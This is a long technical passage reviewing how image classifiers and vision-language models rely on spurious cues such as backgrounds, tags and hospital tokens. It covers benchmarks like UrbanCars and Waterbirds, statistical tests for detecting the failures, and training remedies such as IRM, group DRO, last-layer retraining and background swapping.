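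The near-zero correlation for UrbanCars partly reflects how the researchers worded the class descriptions. When they used 80 standard phrasings instead, the correlation rose to 0.19, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance with 194 models. The wording could also lower worst-group accuracy regardless of background, because the country cars include vans but the descriptions for that class mention only trucks, jeeps and pickups. Even a model that recognises a van has no good option to choose.

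Larger models do better on other tests. *From What to How* (2025) finds that larger CLIP models are consistently better at separating real examples of a class from images that contain only a spurious cue for it. Wang and colleagues report that more parameters and better training data also help on CounterAnimal.

### How much does curation explain?

Sarridis and colleagues put more emphasis on training data quality. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated set of about two billion captioned images, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered set of similar size, averaged 54.1%. The researchers attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone.

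Their other averages make that doubtful. DFNDR-2B adds further processing, called dataset reinforcement, to the curated set DFN-2B. DFN-2B itself averaged only 62.8%, so most of the gap may come from the reinforcement or from the models trained with it. MetaCLIP2-2.5B, also curated, averaged 49.7%, below the unfiltered set. The filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although DataComp-1B was 28 points ahead on CelebA. In comparisons with the same model family, patch size and resolution, curated and larger sets tended to do better. Curation probably helps, but how much depends on the method and the benchmark.

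A survey of finished models can't establish whether more data improves worst-group accuracy, because developers chose which architecture to combine with which data and may have given their best data to their best designs. A correlation of 0.41 between the amount of data and worst-group accuracy could come from the data, from longer training or from something else that well-funded teams do. Finding out would require training the same model several times and changing only the data, which is expensive at this scale.

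### What a fall on CounterAnimal measures

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal because researchers had typically designed earlier tests around the mistakes of ImageNet-trained networks. CLIP might look robust on such a test just because it learned different spurious cues from different data. According to the project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, the ranking reverses on CounterAnimal, where ImageNet networks do about as well as CLIP models on usual backgrounds and better on unusual ones.

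The same objection applies in reverse to CounterAnimal, which, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, divides its images into easy and hard sets according to CLIP's accuracy. If researchers select images that one type of model often misclassifies, another type will probably do better on them. Together, the tests show that each type of model has its own weaknesses, but not which type relies less on backgrounds overall.

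Agarwal and colleagues also doubt that backgrounds cause the fall in accuracy. Their method groups similar patches of an image, blocks the model from using each group in turn and measures how much the match between image and label weakens. They count a mistake as background-driven if the patches that mattered most lie mainly outside the animal. The CLIP model they tested got 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors were background-driven. Background-driven mistakes therefore account for about 1.4 of the 14.5 points between the two sets. In most of its mistakes, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, and some of the hard images showed the animal in an unusual pose.

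Their figure probably understates the effect of backgrounds. When the scores for jaguar and cheetah are almost tied, a small contribution from the background can decide the answer, even if nearly all of the match comes from the cat. The method would count this error as a confusion between similar animals, although a different background would have corrected it. The worked example predicts that context does the most damage in these cases, where the object evidence is weak.

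The COVAR benchmark, built to separate the causes, uses an image-editing model to place objects from each of 33 ImageNet classes in 20 surroundings. The same CLIP model lost 23.8 points on average. Some classes lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points, so the average is a poor guide to the loss for any particular class.

### Familiar conditions, pasted objects and small groups

A high score can mean that a model has learned to ignore a nuisance, or only that it has already seen the test conditions. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warns that pretraining can leak information about test conditions that are supposed to be new. The problem is worse for models trained on billions of web images, which presumably include many with fog, snow and oddly placed animals. Such a model may still work well in fog, but its score is no evidence of how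 it will perform in conditions that are rare on the web.

Every UrbanCars image is a composite of pasted objects, so pasting alone can't explain why a model does worse when the background conflicts with the car. But pasting can make the car harder to recognise, which gives the context more influence. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation program to isolate objects before classifying them and reached 100% on UrbanCars, so the pasted cars still contain enough evidence to identify them. However, one of their methods for choosing which region to classify uses the correct label, so this result is an upper limit and not a score that anyone could reach in practice.

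Worst-group accuracy is also calculated from small numbers of images. Nearly all the individual UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which implies 125 test images per group. A group with a true accuracy of 50% could easily score from 41% to 59%. Taking the lowest of several noisy scores also biases the result downwards. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in all eight groups, its worst-group score would still average about 75%. Random variation of this size can't explain a range from 31.2% to 86.4%, but it could explain many of the smaller differences that researchers use to rank models and methods.

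## How to detect and characterise an invariance failure

A benchmark can show that a model fails without showing why. When the camera-trap network's error rate doubled at new sites, the cause could have been the background, the light or the camera angle, and the result was little help in predicting errors at the next site. Anyone who wants to use such a model needs different kinds of evidence to find out whether it fails, what the failure depends on, and whether it will fail on unlabelled images.

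### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct check for a suspected nuisance variable is a paired test, which runs the model on each image and on a counterfactual copy that differs only in that variable. In a test of cow recognition, for example, both images in a pair show the same cow, so a difference in accuracy can't be explained by one set having cows that are harder to recognise.

Suppose a model sees 400 photographs of cows on grass and 400 copies with sand in place of the grass (all numbers invented).

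| | Right on sand | Wrong on sand |
|---|---|---|
| Right on grass | 260 | 60 |
| Wrong on grass | 12 | 68 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 68%, a net loss of 12 points. To check whether chance could explain this, look only at the 72 pairs in which the model got one image right and the other wrong. If the ground made no difference, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. We would expect about 36 in each direction, with a standard deviation of √72/2, or 4.2. The observed 60 is 5.7 standard deviations above that. The square of this figure is McNemar's statistic,

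(60 − 12)² / (60 + 12) = 32.

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value as high as 32 less than once in ten million times.

The 95% interval for the loss runs from 8 to 16 points. Two separate sets of 400 photographs with the same accuracies would give an interval of 6 to 18 points, and each set would need more than twice as many photographs to match the width of the paired interval. The paired interval assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten altered copies of each of 40 photographs would contain much less information than 400 different photographs.

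The statistic measures a change in accuracy, not a lack of invariance. If 36 pairs had gone from right to wrong and 36 from wrong to right, it would be zero, even though changing the ground would have altered the answer for 18% of the images. How often the answer changes is therefore worth reporting along with the net loss in accuracy.

An edit can also change more than intended, so a fair test includes a control, such as Xiao and colleagues' same-class backgrounds. This kind of paired test can't detect excessive invariance, so it needs a companion test in which the right answer changes, such as the coloured-ball test for robots.

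The type of error also helps characterise the failure. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) found that segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, can outline an object largely correctly and still give it the wrong class. The more strongly objects and scenes were correlated in training, the more often this happened on images that broke the pairing. A score that only measures how well the outlines overlap would miss such errors, so the researchers separately count correct pixels, pixels with the wrong object class and pixels mistaken for background.

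### Small groups and graded changes

The images that matter most are often the rarest, so accuracy on them is hard to estimate precisely. If a model is right on 35 of 50 waterbirds on land, its accuracy in that group is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. Narrowing it to three percentage points either way would take about 900 such images.

Small groups also make it hard to choose between models. If one model's true accuracy is 70% and another's is 80%, the worse model will score at least as high as the better one about 15% of the time on a group of 50 images, and about half the time on a group of five. Delzer and Bender (2026) had this problem in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* when they compared remedies under realistic conditions, with little data and the same strong correlation in the validation images as in the training images.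 They had too few validation images that went against the correlation to choose a model or training settings reliably.

A single score can also hide how accuracy falls as a change gets stronger. Two models might both average 80% accuracy over five densities of fog, with one falling steadily from 90% to 70% and the other staying at 98% until the thickest fog, where it drops to 8%. A response curve, which plots accuracy against the strength of the change, shows the difference.

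Varying a second factor at the same time helps show what the failure depends on. The table uses the rule from the cow and camel example, trained with class means of ±1 and 95% matching backgrounds. The rule stays fixed while fog or a close-up changes the strength of the object evidence.

| Class means in use | Accuracy on usual background | Accuracy on wrong background |
|---|---|---|
| ±3 (very clear) | 100% | 94% |
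| ±2 | 100% | 70% |
| ±1 (as in training) | 99% | 32% |
| ±0.5 | 98% | 17% |
| 0 (object invisible) | 93% | 7% |

The wrong background would lower accuracy by 6 points in a test on very clear pictures and by 67 points in a test on pictures like those in training. If a rule ignored the background, fog would lower both columns equally.

### Looking for a cue that nobody suspected

A paired test requires someone to think of the nuisance first. To find unknown cues, researchers commonly use *heat maps*, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the model's output f(x) and divides it among the parts of the model that produced it, then among the parts that fed those, until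 every pixel p has a share R_p, with

Σ R_p = f(x).

Researchers used heat maps to examine an older type of image classifier (a Fisher vector model) that recognised horses very well on a standard test set. The heat maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. To test whether the classifier relied on this tag, the researchers edited the images. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's evidence for a horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse".

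Thousands of heat maps are too many to study by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also introduced SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps automatically. For the horse pictures it found four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the source tag in upright pictures, and the source tag in wide pictures. It also revealed that a neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make pictures square, which was usually plain blue because aeroplane pictures have sky at the edges. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

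A heat map shows which part of an image a model relies on, but may not show which feature of that part it uses. If the map highlights a cow's flank, the model could be using the outline, the hide's texture or its colour in evening light. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that detects manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph with stored photographs of flawless products. The heat maps pointed mostly to the real defects, with some contribution from the background. The researchers did not discover that the program also relied on very fine patterns unrelated to defects until they separated the evidence by fineness of detail. Resizing the photographs with a better method removed those patterns, and the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%.

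*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared heat maps with outlines of the true defects and found that every model it studied was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

Another approach is to group a model's errors and look for something the images in a group share. This can find a real weakness, but the lowest of many noisy scores tends to look bad even if nothing is wrong, as with worst-group accuracy. A group found this way therefore needs a second test on new images. Grouping can also miss a real cue. Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy works poorly when the features are complex or the images that break the correlation are very rare, and those rare groups are the ones people most need to find.

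Researchers can also inspect the features inside a network. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a layer's responses into "concepts" and uses gradients to find those that might be spurious, without labels for the background or any other nuisance. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how concepts in a vision transformer affect each other, and reports candidate spurious cues for ImageNet's freight car and hummingbird classes. Feature inspection misleads if people misname a concept, or if the network represents something that doesn't affect its answer. Researchers can again check by intervening. When *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* suppressed the suspected concepts, worst-group accuracy rose substantially on Waterbirds and CelebA, so the networks must have been using something that the suppression removed.

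### Unexpected associations in vision-language models

Most of these methods start from a classification task with right and wrong answers. A CLIP-type model often has a vaguer job, such as ranking photographs by how well they match the word "expensive", where nobody can count errors. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, introduced a method for such cases:

1. Collect images of one kind of thing, such as televisions, and have a captioning model describe each one.
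2. Have a language model extract the objects and attributes from the captions, and merge those that mean the same.
3. Rank the images with the model under test for a query such as "expensive", and keep the top k.
4. For each attribute, subtract its share of all the images from its share of the top k.

A large positive or negative difference suggests that the model links the attribute with the query. For example, the model AIMv2 ranked smiling faces higher for the query "good".

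The captioning model may be biased too, but Parent and colleagues prove that this doesn't necessarily reverse the result. Let α be the probability that the captioner mentions a smile that is there and β the probability that it mentions one that isn't. If the true difference in the share of smiles is Δ, the expected observed difference is (α − β)Δ, which has the correct sign as long as α exceeds β. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points appears as 14 points on average.

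The proof assumes that the captioner makes errors at the same rates in the top images as in the rest. Two models trained on similar web data might share a bias, and then this could fail. Suppose 40% of faces smile both in the top k and overall, but the captioner notices 95% of the smiles in the top images and 80% elsewhere. SPELUNKA would report a difference of 6 points that doesn't exist. The proof also covers only fairly large differences in small samples. For the top 100 of 2,000 images, its 95% guarantee requires an expected observed difference of more than 15 points, while many of the reported ones are 5 to 7. (Parent and colleagues judge significance by resampling the images instead.)

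The best evidence for SPELUNKA comes from a planted cue. The researchers turned a random half of their television pictures grey and queried a CLIP model for "expensive". SPELUNKA identified "black-and-white" as the most biased attribute because none of the top 20 images was grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries. Choosing the pictures at random also rules out the explanation that the grey ones showed cheaper televisions. Ordinary attributes aren't assigned at random, so if smiling faces rank higher, the cause could be the smile or something that often accompanies it in the photographs.

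The other tests are less convincing. On Waterbirds, the method extracted words such as "water" and "trees" from captions, which shows that it can name the backgrounds but not that it measured their link with the birds. Parent and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which images would rank in the top 5%, using each image's similarity to 16 extracted attributes. Its average AUROC was 0.93, so it scored a random top image above a random other image 93% of the time. But the same CLIP model supplied both the similarities and the ranking, so some success was likely. The attributes did beat four adapted rival methods that had the same advantage. But an attribute that predicts the ranking may be legitimate, and Parent and colleagues leave that judgement to people.

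### Without labels

The new images that a model receives in use are usually unlabelled. One way to test whether the *inputs* have changed without labels is to train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If it does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the two sets differ.

Such a test can flag a harmless change, such as a new file format, and miss a harmful one. In the cow and camel example with random backgrounds, half the pictures show cows and half show grass both before and after the shift. Only the combinations of animal and background have changed, so a test that compares one feature at a time would miss the shift.

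Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images is harder, because the same images could occur whether the model's answers were all right or all wrong. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with complete knowledge of the training distribution and of the new images, we can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if assumptions about the shift uniquely determine p(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, under the new conditions. Therefore, no single method can work for every shift.

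Two common assumptions about how data has shifted can give different accuracy estimates for the same data. Suppose 10% of patients in the training data have pneumonia, and a model flags 80% of them and 5% of the healthy patients, or 12.5% of everyone. At a new hospital it flags 42.5%. If X-rays of ill and healthy patients look the same as before and only the proportion of ill patients has changed, half the patients are now ill and accuracy is 87.5%. If instead flagged and unflagged patients are each as likely to be ill as before, 64% of flagged patients are ill and accuracy is 83.4%. The estimates differ most for false alarms, which affect 2.5% of all patients under the first assumption and 15.3% under the second. Choosing between the assumptions requires labelling some of the new X-rays.

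Researchers often estimate accuracy from a model's confidence. Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. If the model is right on 90% of familiar images, 90% of them will exceed the threshold. If only 70% of the new images exceed it, ATC estimates an accuracy of 70%. For re-collected ImageNet photographs and artistic versions of ImageNet objects, one version of ATC was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 for older methods. But when the classes contained kinds of object missing from training, its average error was 7 to 18 points.

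Garg and colleagues prove that, in a simple task where the object feature always determines the label, ATC still works when the spurious correlation changes. ATC fails in the cow and camel example, where the object evidence is noisy. It would set its threshold so that 96.0% of training-like images exceed it. With random backgrounds, it would then estimate an accuracy of 81%, but the true accuracy is 65.6%. The estimate is too high because the classifier gets 68% of mismatched images wrong but has low confidence in only 36% of them. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that, in general, once a model has learned a spurious cue, its uncertainty also depends on that cue, and it can be confidently wrong.

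Agreement between models can also be used to estimate accuracy under shift. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer on familiar images and on new ones, which takes no labels. Where accuracy on the new images followed a straight line when plotted against ordinary accuracy, agreement followed nearly the same line. On the FMoW satellite images, for example, the agreement line predicts that a network with 60% ordinary accuracy will score about 55% on the new images, and the true accuracy line gives 53%. Where the line held, the average error was 2 points or less. The linear pattern broke down on the hospital data of Camelyon17 and the camera-trap images of iWildCam, but the agreement scores were scattered there too, so people can see the warning without labels.

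An invariance failure may not always lower agreement between models. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that agreement can rise while models are consistently wrong, as might happen if they have all learned the same background cue.

| What the estimate assumes | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| The same image has the same label probabilities as before | A background that now goes with other labels, when the object is hard to see |
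| Images of each class look the same as before | New backgrounds, lighting or scanners within a class |
| Low confidence is as common as error | Confident mistakes from a spurious cue, or unfamiliar kinds of object |
| Networks agree about as their accuracy would predict | A cue that misleads all of them in the same way |

More than one of these can change at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses cases where the population changes and data quality deteriorates at the same time, and notes that earlier work mostly made strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

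Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten accuracy estimators on 29 data sets with 1,444 trained models. They called an estimator effective if its ranking of the models had a correlation above 0.7 with the ranking by true accuracy. Nine of the ten were effective on small photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. Only one was effective on Waterbirds, one on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, and none on CelebA. Some correlations were strongly negative, so choosing the model with the highest estimated accuracy would have meant choosing one of the worst.

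Spurious correlations are probably only part of the reason. For these three data sets, Yu and colleagues tested on the worst group alone, in which every image has the same label. One family of estimators compares the mix of a model's predictions with the mix of labels in familiar data. If a model correctly labels every waterbird on land, its predictions are all the same, which these estimators treat as a very large shift. Their correlations on Waterbirds were −0.96 and −0.88. But estimators that don't need a variety of labels also did badly on these groups, though they mostly did well on single-class groups from another data set without a strong spurious correlation.

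### Chest X-rays

All of these problems occur together in chest X-rays. Radiographers often place a small metal token on the patient or plate, and it appears in the image. Ye and colleagues mention networks that recognised pneumonia from these tokens, which differ between hospitals, instead of from signs of disease in the lungs.

A mark of this kind is useful in training if pneumonia is more common at one hospital than another. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of X-rays, and 40% of patients at one have pneumonia but only 2% at the other. A program that used only the mark would have an AUROC of 0.79 on the combined data. Within either hospital, or at a third, its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than guessing. Scoring each hospital separately would therefore reveal a problem that a combined score on a test set from the same two hospitals would hide.

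John Zech and colleagues exposed this kind of reliance in pneumonia detectors in 2018 by testing them at other hospitals, and Alex DeGrave and colleagues did the same for COVID-19 detectors in 2021. A drop in performance at another hospital doesn't by itself show that the token is the cause, because the patients, scanners and doctors' labelling practices may differ too. A paired test can separate these explanations. If covering the token changes the model's answer for the same patient, and covering an equally large blank patch doesn't, the model uses the token.

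Kauffmann and colleagues studied a version of the problem that starts before anyone trains a detector. They imitated the early pandemic, when COVID-19 X-rays were scarce, by combining 2,597 older X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a public collection that included COVID-19 cases. They fed the X-rays into PubMedCLIP, a medical CLIP-type model, and trained a simple classifier on its output. Averaged over the two classes, accuracy was 88.6%. The classifier got every NIH X-ray right, but in the public collection it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it.

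To find out why, the researchers used heat maps showing which parts of two images make a model treat them as similar. In their examples, PubMedCLIP matched COVID-19 cases by the writing on the X-rays. That would explain the false alarms if other pictures in the collection carried similar writing. Measuring how much of the 40% comes from writing would take a test with the writing removed, but the examples show that a shared model can pass the same weakness to every detector built on it. CLIP itself had a similar fault, and a classifier built on it to distinguish kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers added the same logo to every picture.

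The later review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists scanner properties as well as hospital identifiers among the cues that influence medical models. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compared heat maps from models trained on different tasks to separate evidence of disease from evidence tied to a patient attribute or other spurious cue. On CheXpert and four other data sets, they found several groups of images that differed in where the shortcut evidence lay and in their error rates. A hospital that covered every token might therefore remove one shortcut and leave others.

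Hospitals would also like to monitor a detector without waiting for doctors to label new X-rays. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust a model's confidence separately for each class, because models tend to be overconfident and a rare disease makes this worse. They report better estimates than earlier methods under a range of shifts. But a correction for each class can't distinguish groups within a class, such as pneumonia patients with and without a familiar token. On CheXpert's worst group, ATC's ranking of the models in *ODP-Bench* was almost unrelated to their true accuracy (a correlation of 0.05), and the ranking by agreement was partly reversed (−0.53). Doctors would still have to label a sample of new X-rays that includes enough patients from such a group to give a useful interval.

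## Training a model to ignore a nuisance variable

A scanner leaves traces all over an image, so a hospital can't cover them the way it can cover the metal tokens in its X-rays. Nuisances like these have to be dealt with in training. Most training methods for this require extra information about the nuisance, such as each image's source or background, and how well they work is evidence about why ordinary training fails.

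### Invariant risk minimisation

ERM pools the training images and discards the information about where each one came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed using that information in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They call each source an *environment*, which could be a country, a hospital or a year. Suppose the ground matches the animal in 80% of photographs from one country and 90% from another. In the log-odds sum, the right weight for grass is log 4, or 1.39, in the first country and log 9, or 2.20, in the second, while the right weight for the object evidence is the same in both. So a rule that is optimal in both countries can't use the ground.

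Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this into a training objective. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the image, and a classifier w, which turns them into an answer. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, IRM looks for the Φ and w that minimise

Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), provided that w is the best classifier for Φ in every environment.

Checking that condition would require a full round of training inside each training step, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. An obvious choice is the distance between w and the best classifier for each environment. But if Φ shrinks the background feature almost to nothing, the best classifier compensates with an enormous weight, so this penalty jumps at exactly the point where the background disappears. Their practical version, IRMv1, uses a slope instead:

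Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the whole model, w is a single number that multiplies its output, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The slope is zero if making all the outputs slightly larger or smaller would not lower the loss in that environment. A model whose weight for grass suits the average of the two countries is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, so the penalty is positive in both.

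The method assumes that the relation between object and label stays the same across environments while the relation between background and label varies. Two random halves of one data set would be useless as environments, because the relation between background and label would be the same in both.

Arjovsky and colleagues also built a test, Colored MNIST, in which a spurious cue, colour, is more reliable during training than the digit itself. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. The digit's colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test.

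*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that IRMv1 can be hard to optimise on two versions of this task. With one optimisation method, its training and test losses were both 0.69 on each version, the same as for a model that gives every image a probability of 50%. Such a model has a penalty of zero because its output is the same for every image. A second method avoided this outcome on one version, where the test loss was 0.47, compared with 0.73 for ERM and 0.24 for an ideal model. A related objective proposed in the same paper reached 0.29.

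### Ways to satisfy the penalty and still use the background

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove that, in their linear model, IRM recovers the right rule if there are more environments than background features. Otherwise, even perfect optimisation gives a solution that uses the background.

Suppose that in one country, the backgrounds of cows and camels differ by 2 units in ground colour and 1 in vegetation, while in another they differ by 1 and 2. Each feature is more informative in one country than in the other, but their sum differs by 3 units in both. If the noise is also the same, the best weight for the sum is the same in both countries, and IRM can't distinguish the sum from object evidence. A third country where both features differ by 2 units would show that the sum isn't invariant, because it would differ by 4 units there.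 But photographs have many background features, and few data sets come from as many distinct sources.

With nonlinear features, adding environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that ignores the background on images resembling the training environments and behaves like an ERM model everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of background features grows, yet its accuracy can be close to zero in an environment where the correlation is reversed. The proof shows that the objective permits such a model, but doesn't show that training would find it. However, networks' tolerance of small shifts in an image is similarly limited to images resembling the training data.

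The slope in IRMv1 also tests only one way of improving the classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a model could use the background and still pass this test, a question that *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) takes up. A short calculation shows that a model can. Suppose the object feature is right 90% of the time, the background matches the label in 80% of images in one environment and 90% in the other, and their errors are independent. The model outputs a number between −1 (camel) and 1 (cow), and the loss is the squared error.

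| Model | Cow-like object on grass | Cow-like object on sand | Penalty | Training loss | Loss if 10% of backgrounds match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the background | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Uses the background | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.76 |

IRMv1 prefers the second model however large λ is, because both penalties are zero and its training loss is lower. In each environment, the model is too confident on one kind of ground and not confident enough on the other, so rescaling all its outputs together wouldn't help. Ordinary training on the pooled images would give 0.96 and 0.23, so in this case the penalty changes very little. (The damage is to the model's confidence. An output of 0.29 still means "cow", so its answers remain right 90% of the time.)

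### The DomainBed comparison

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven data sets, each with several environments. Earlier results were hard to compare because papers had used different data, networks and ways of choosing settings. On the new testbed, DomainBed, carefully implemented empirical risk minimization (ERM) performed as well as the best published methods on every data set.

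Part of the explanation is how researchers choose a model. Every method has settings, such as λ, that researchers must choose without seeing the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard an algorithm as incomplete if it doesn't specify how to do this, so they tested three selection criteria.

Three years later, *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) still found that no method convincingly beat ERM on standard benchmarks. The audit by Salaudeen and colleagues suggests that on most of the leading data sets, including some from DomainBed, relying on a spurious cue doesn't lower a model's score, so a method that removes the background can score no better than ERM, or worse. These benchmark results are therefore good evidence that the methods don't solve distribution shift in general, but weak evidence about how they perform when a spurious cue reverses.

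### Methods that use group labels

If someone has labelled the background in each image, training can target the rare combinations directly. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds to test one such method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, who use it as one stage of their own method, write its objective as

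minimise over models: max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g,

where L_g is the average loss on group g and the weights q_g add up to one. After each step, the program multiplies q_g by exp(η L_g) and rescales. With their step size η of 0.01, a group whose loss stays 1 higher than another's gains about 1% in relative weight per step, or a factor of 2.7 after 100 steps.

Arjovsky and colleagues argue against minimising the worst loss over a set of environments by proving that, under some conditions, this is equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the losses. If the background matches the bird in 80% of images in one environment and 90% in the other, every weighted average has a match rate between 80% and 90%, so the background remains useful for prediction. But the groups in Waterbirds separate matching images from mismatched ones, so reweighting them can bring the match rate down to 50%. Group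 DRO therefore depends on group labels that separate out the images where the correlation fails.

Reweighting the training losses stops working once a network fits every training image, because all the losses are then close to zero and the weights have little effect. Researchers usually prevent this by stopping training early or penalising large network parameters.

A simpler approach is to balance the groups, either by giving rare ones a fixed extra weight or by discarding images from common ones. Only discarding images removes geometric skew, but it can eliminate most of the training data. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 training images, so four equal groups would leave 224 of the 4,795.

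### Retraining only the last layer

In 2022 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues introduced a cheaper method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), which leaves nearly the whole network as ordinary training produced it. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, describe the steps:

1. Train a network with ERM and remove its last layer, which turns features into an answer.
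2. Run a held-out set of images through the rest of the network and record the features. Each group must have the same number of images.
3. Fit a new last layer to those features by logistic regression. To make the result stable, repeat this on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

Retraining the last layer of an ERM model raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1%. Group DRO reached 90.6% without this retraining and 90% with it. Across six image and text data sets, no specialised method beat the retrained ERM models by more than one or two points.

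A new last layer can only reweight the features it receives, so the ERM network must have contained usable information about the bird but given it too little weight. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO also mainly improves how features are weighted, rather than the features themselves.

This inference is limited because the networks had already trained on ImageNet, which has many kinds of bird, so they may have learned the bird features before seeing any Waterbirds images. Izmailov and colleagues found that pretraining strongly affects the quality of the features. But they also got similar results on satellite images and chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, so pretraining probably doesn't fully explain the results.

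The features are not always good enough, either. With a newer pretrained network, ConvNeXt, DFR reached 97% on Waterbirds, which suggests that some of the older network's remaining errors came from its features. On the satellite images, the same approach reached only 50% in the worst region.

DFR also needs images that break the correlation. *Automated Background Swapping* compared several methods on Waterbirds with and without the mismatched birds. The table gives worst-group accuracy from that study and the other two.

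| Study and training images | ERM | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izmailov and colleagues, all images | 68.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| Yadav and colleagues, all images | 70.8% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| *Automated Background Swapping*, all images | 74.9% | 82.2% | 90.7% |
| *Automated Background Swapping*, no mismatched birds | 33.4% | 27.6% | 15.1% |

In the last row, neither method has any images that show whether the bird or the background determines the label, so DFR's drop to 15.1% doesn't mean that the bird features were missing.

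The figures for group DRO differ by more than nine points between studies of the same data. The lowest comes from the study that used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, while Izmailov and colleagues tuned group DRO for worst-group accuracy. This supports the DomainBed argument about model selection. It also means that a difference of a point or two between methods is hard to interpret.

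### Changing the backgrounds

When no training image breaks the correlation, researchers can make images that do. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* does this with bird photos. People mark which squares of a coarse grid contain the bird in 287 images, and a small network learns from them to separate bird from background in the rest. A second network fills the hole left by each bird. The program then resizes, moves and rotates the birds, pastes them onto randomly chosen backgrounds, and trains an ordinary classifier on the results.

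Although the original data contained no mismatched birds, the classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 33.4% for ERM. An older method that used exact outlines of every bird reached 79.1%. On a new set of generated vehicle pictures, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%, or to 90.1% with exact outlines.

These gains are some of the most direct evidence about the cause of the failures. Only the images had changed, while the classifier and its objective were the ordinary ones. So neither the classifier nor the objective prevents the network from learning to recognize the bird, but the original images did too little to favor the bird over the background as a cue. The 287 marked images supplied the missing information about what counts as the object.

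The quality of the filling mattered little, since filling the holes with the picture's average colour lowered performance by only about two points. Marking too little of the bird lowered it much more, probably because the parts of the bird left in the "background" still predicted its old label.

Yadav and colleagues generate new backgrounds instead of reusing old ones. They cut the bird out of each training image with existing segmentation models and use an image generator to create four new backgrounds for it, from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". They then use contrastive learning to train the network to give the same bird similar representations on different backgrounds, and fine-tune it with group DRO.

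They report 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, the highest in their comparison, but last-layer retraining scored 92.3% and an older method that recombines parts of images scored 92.4%, differences within the variation between runs. The gain was clearer on MetaShift, another benchmark of objects in unusual contexts, where their method scored 81.7% and the next best scored 78.3%.

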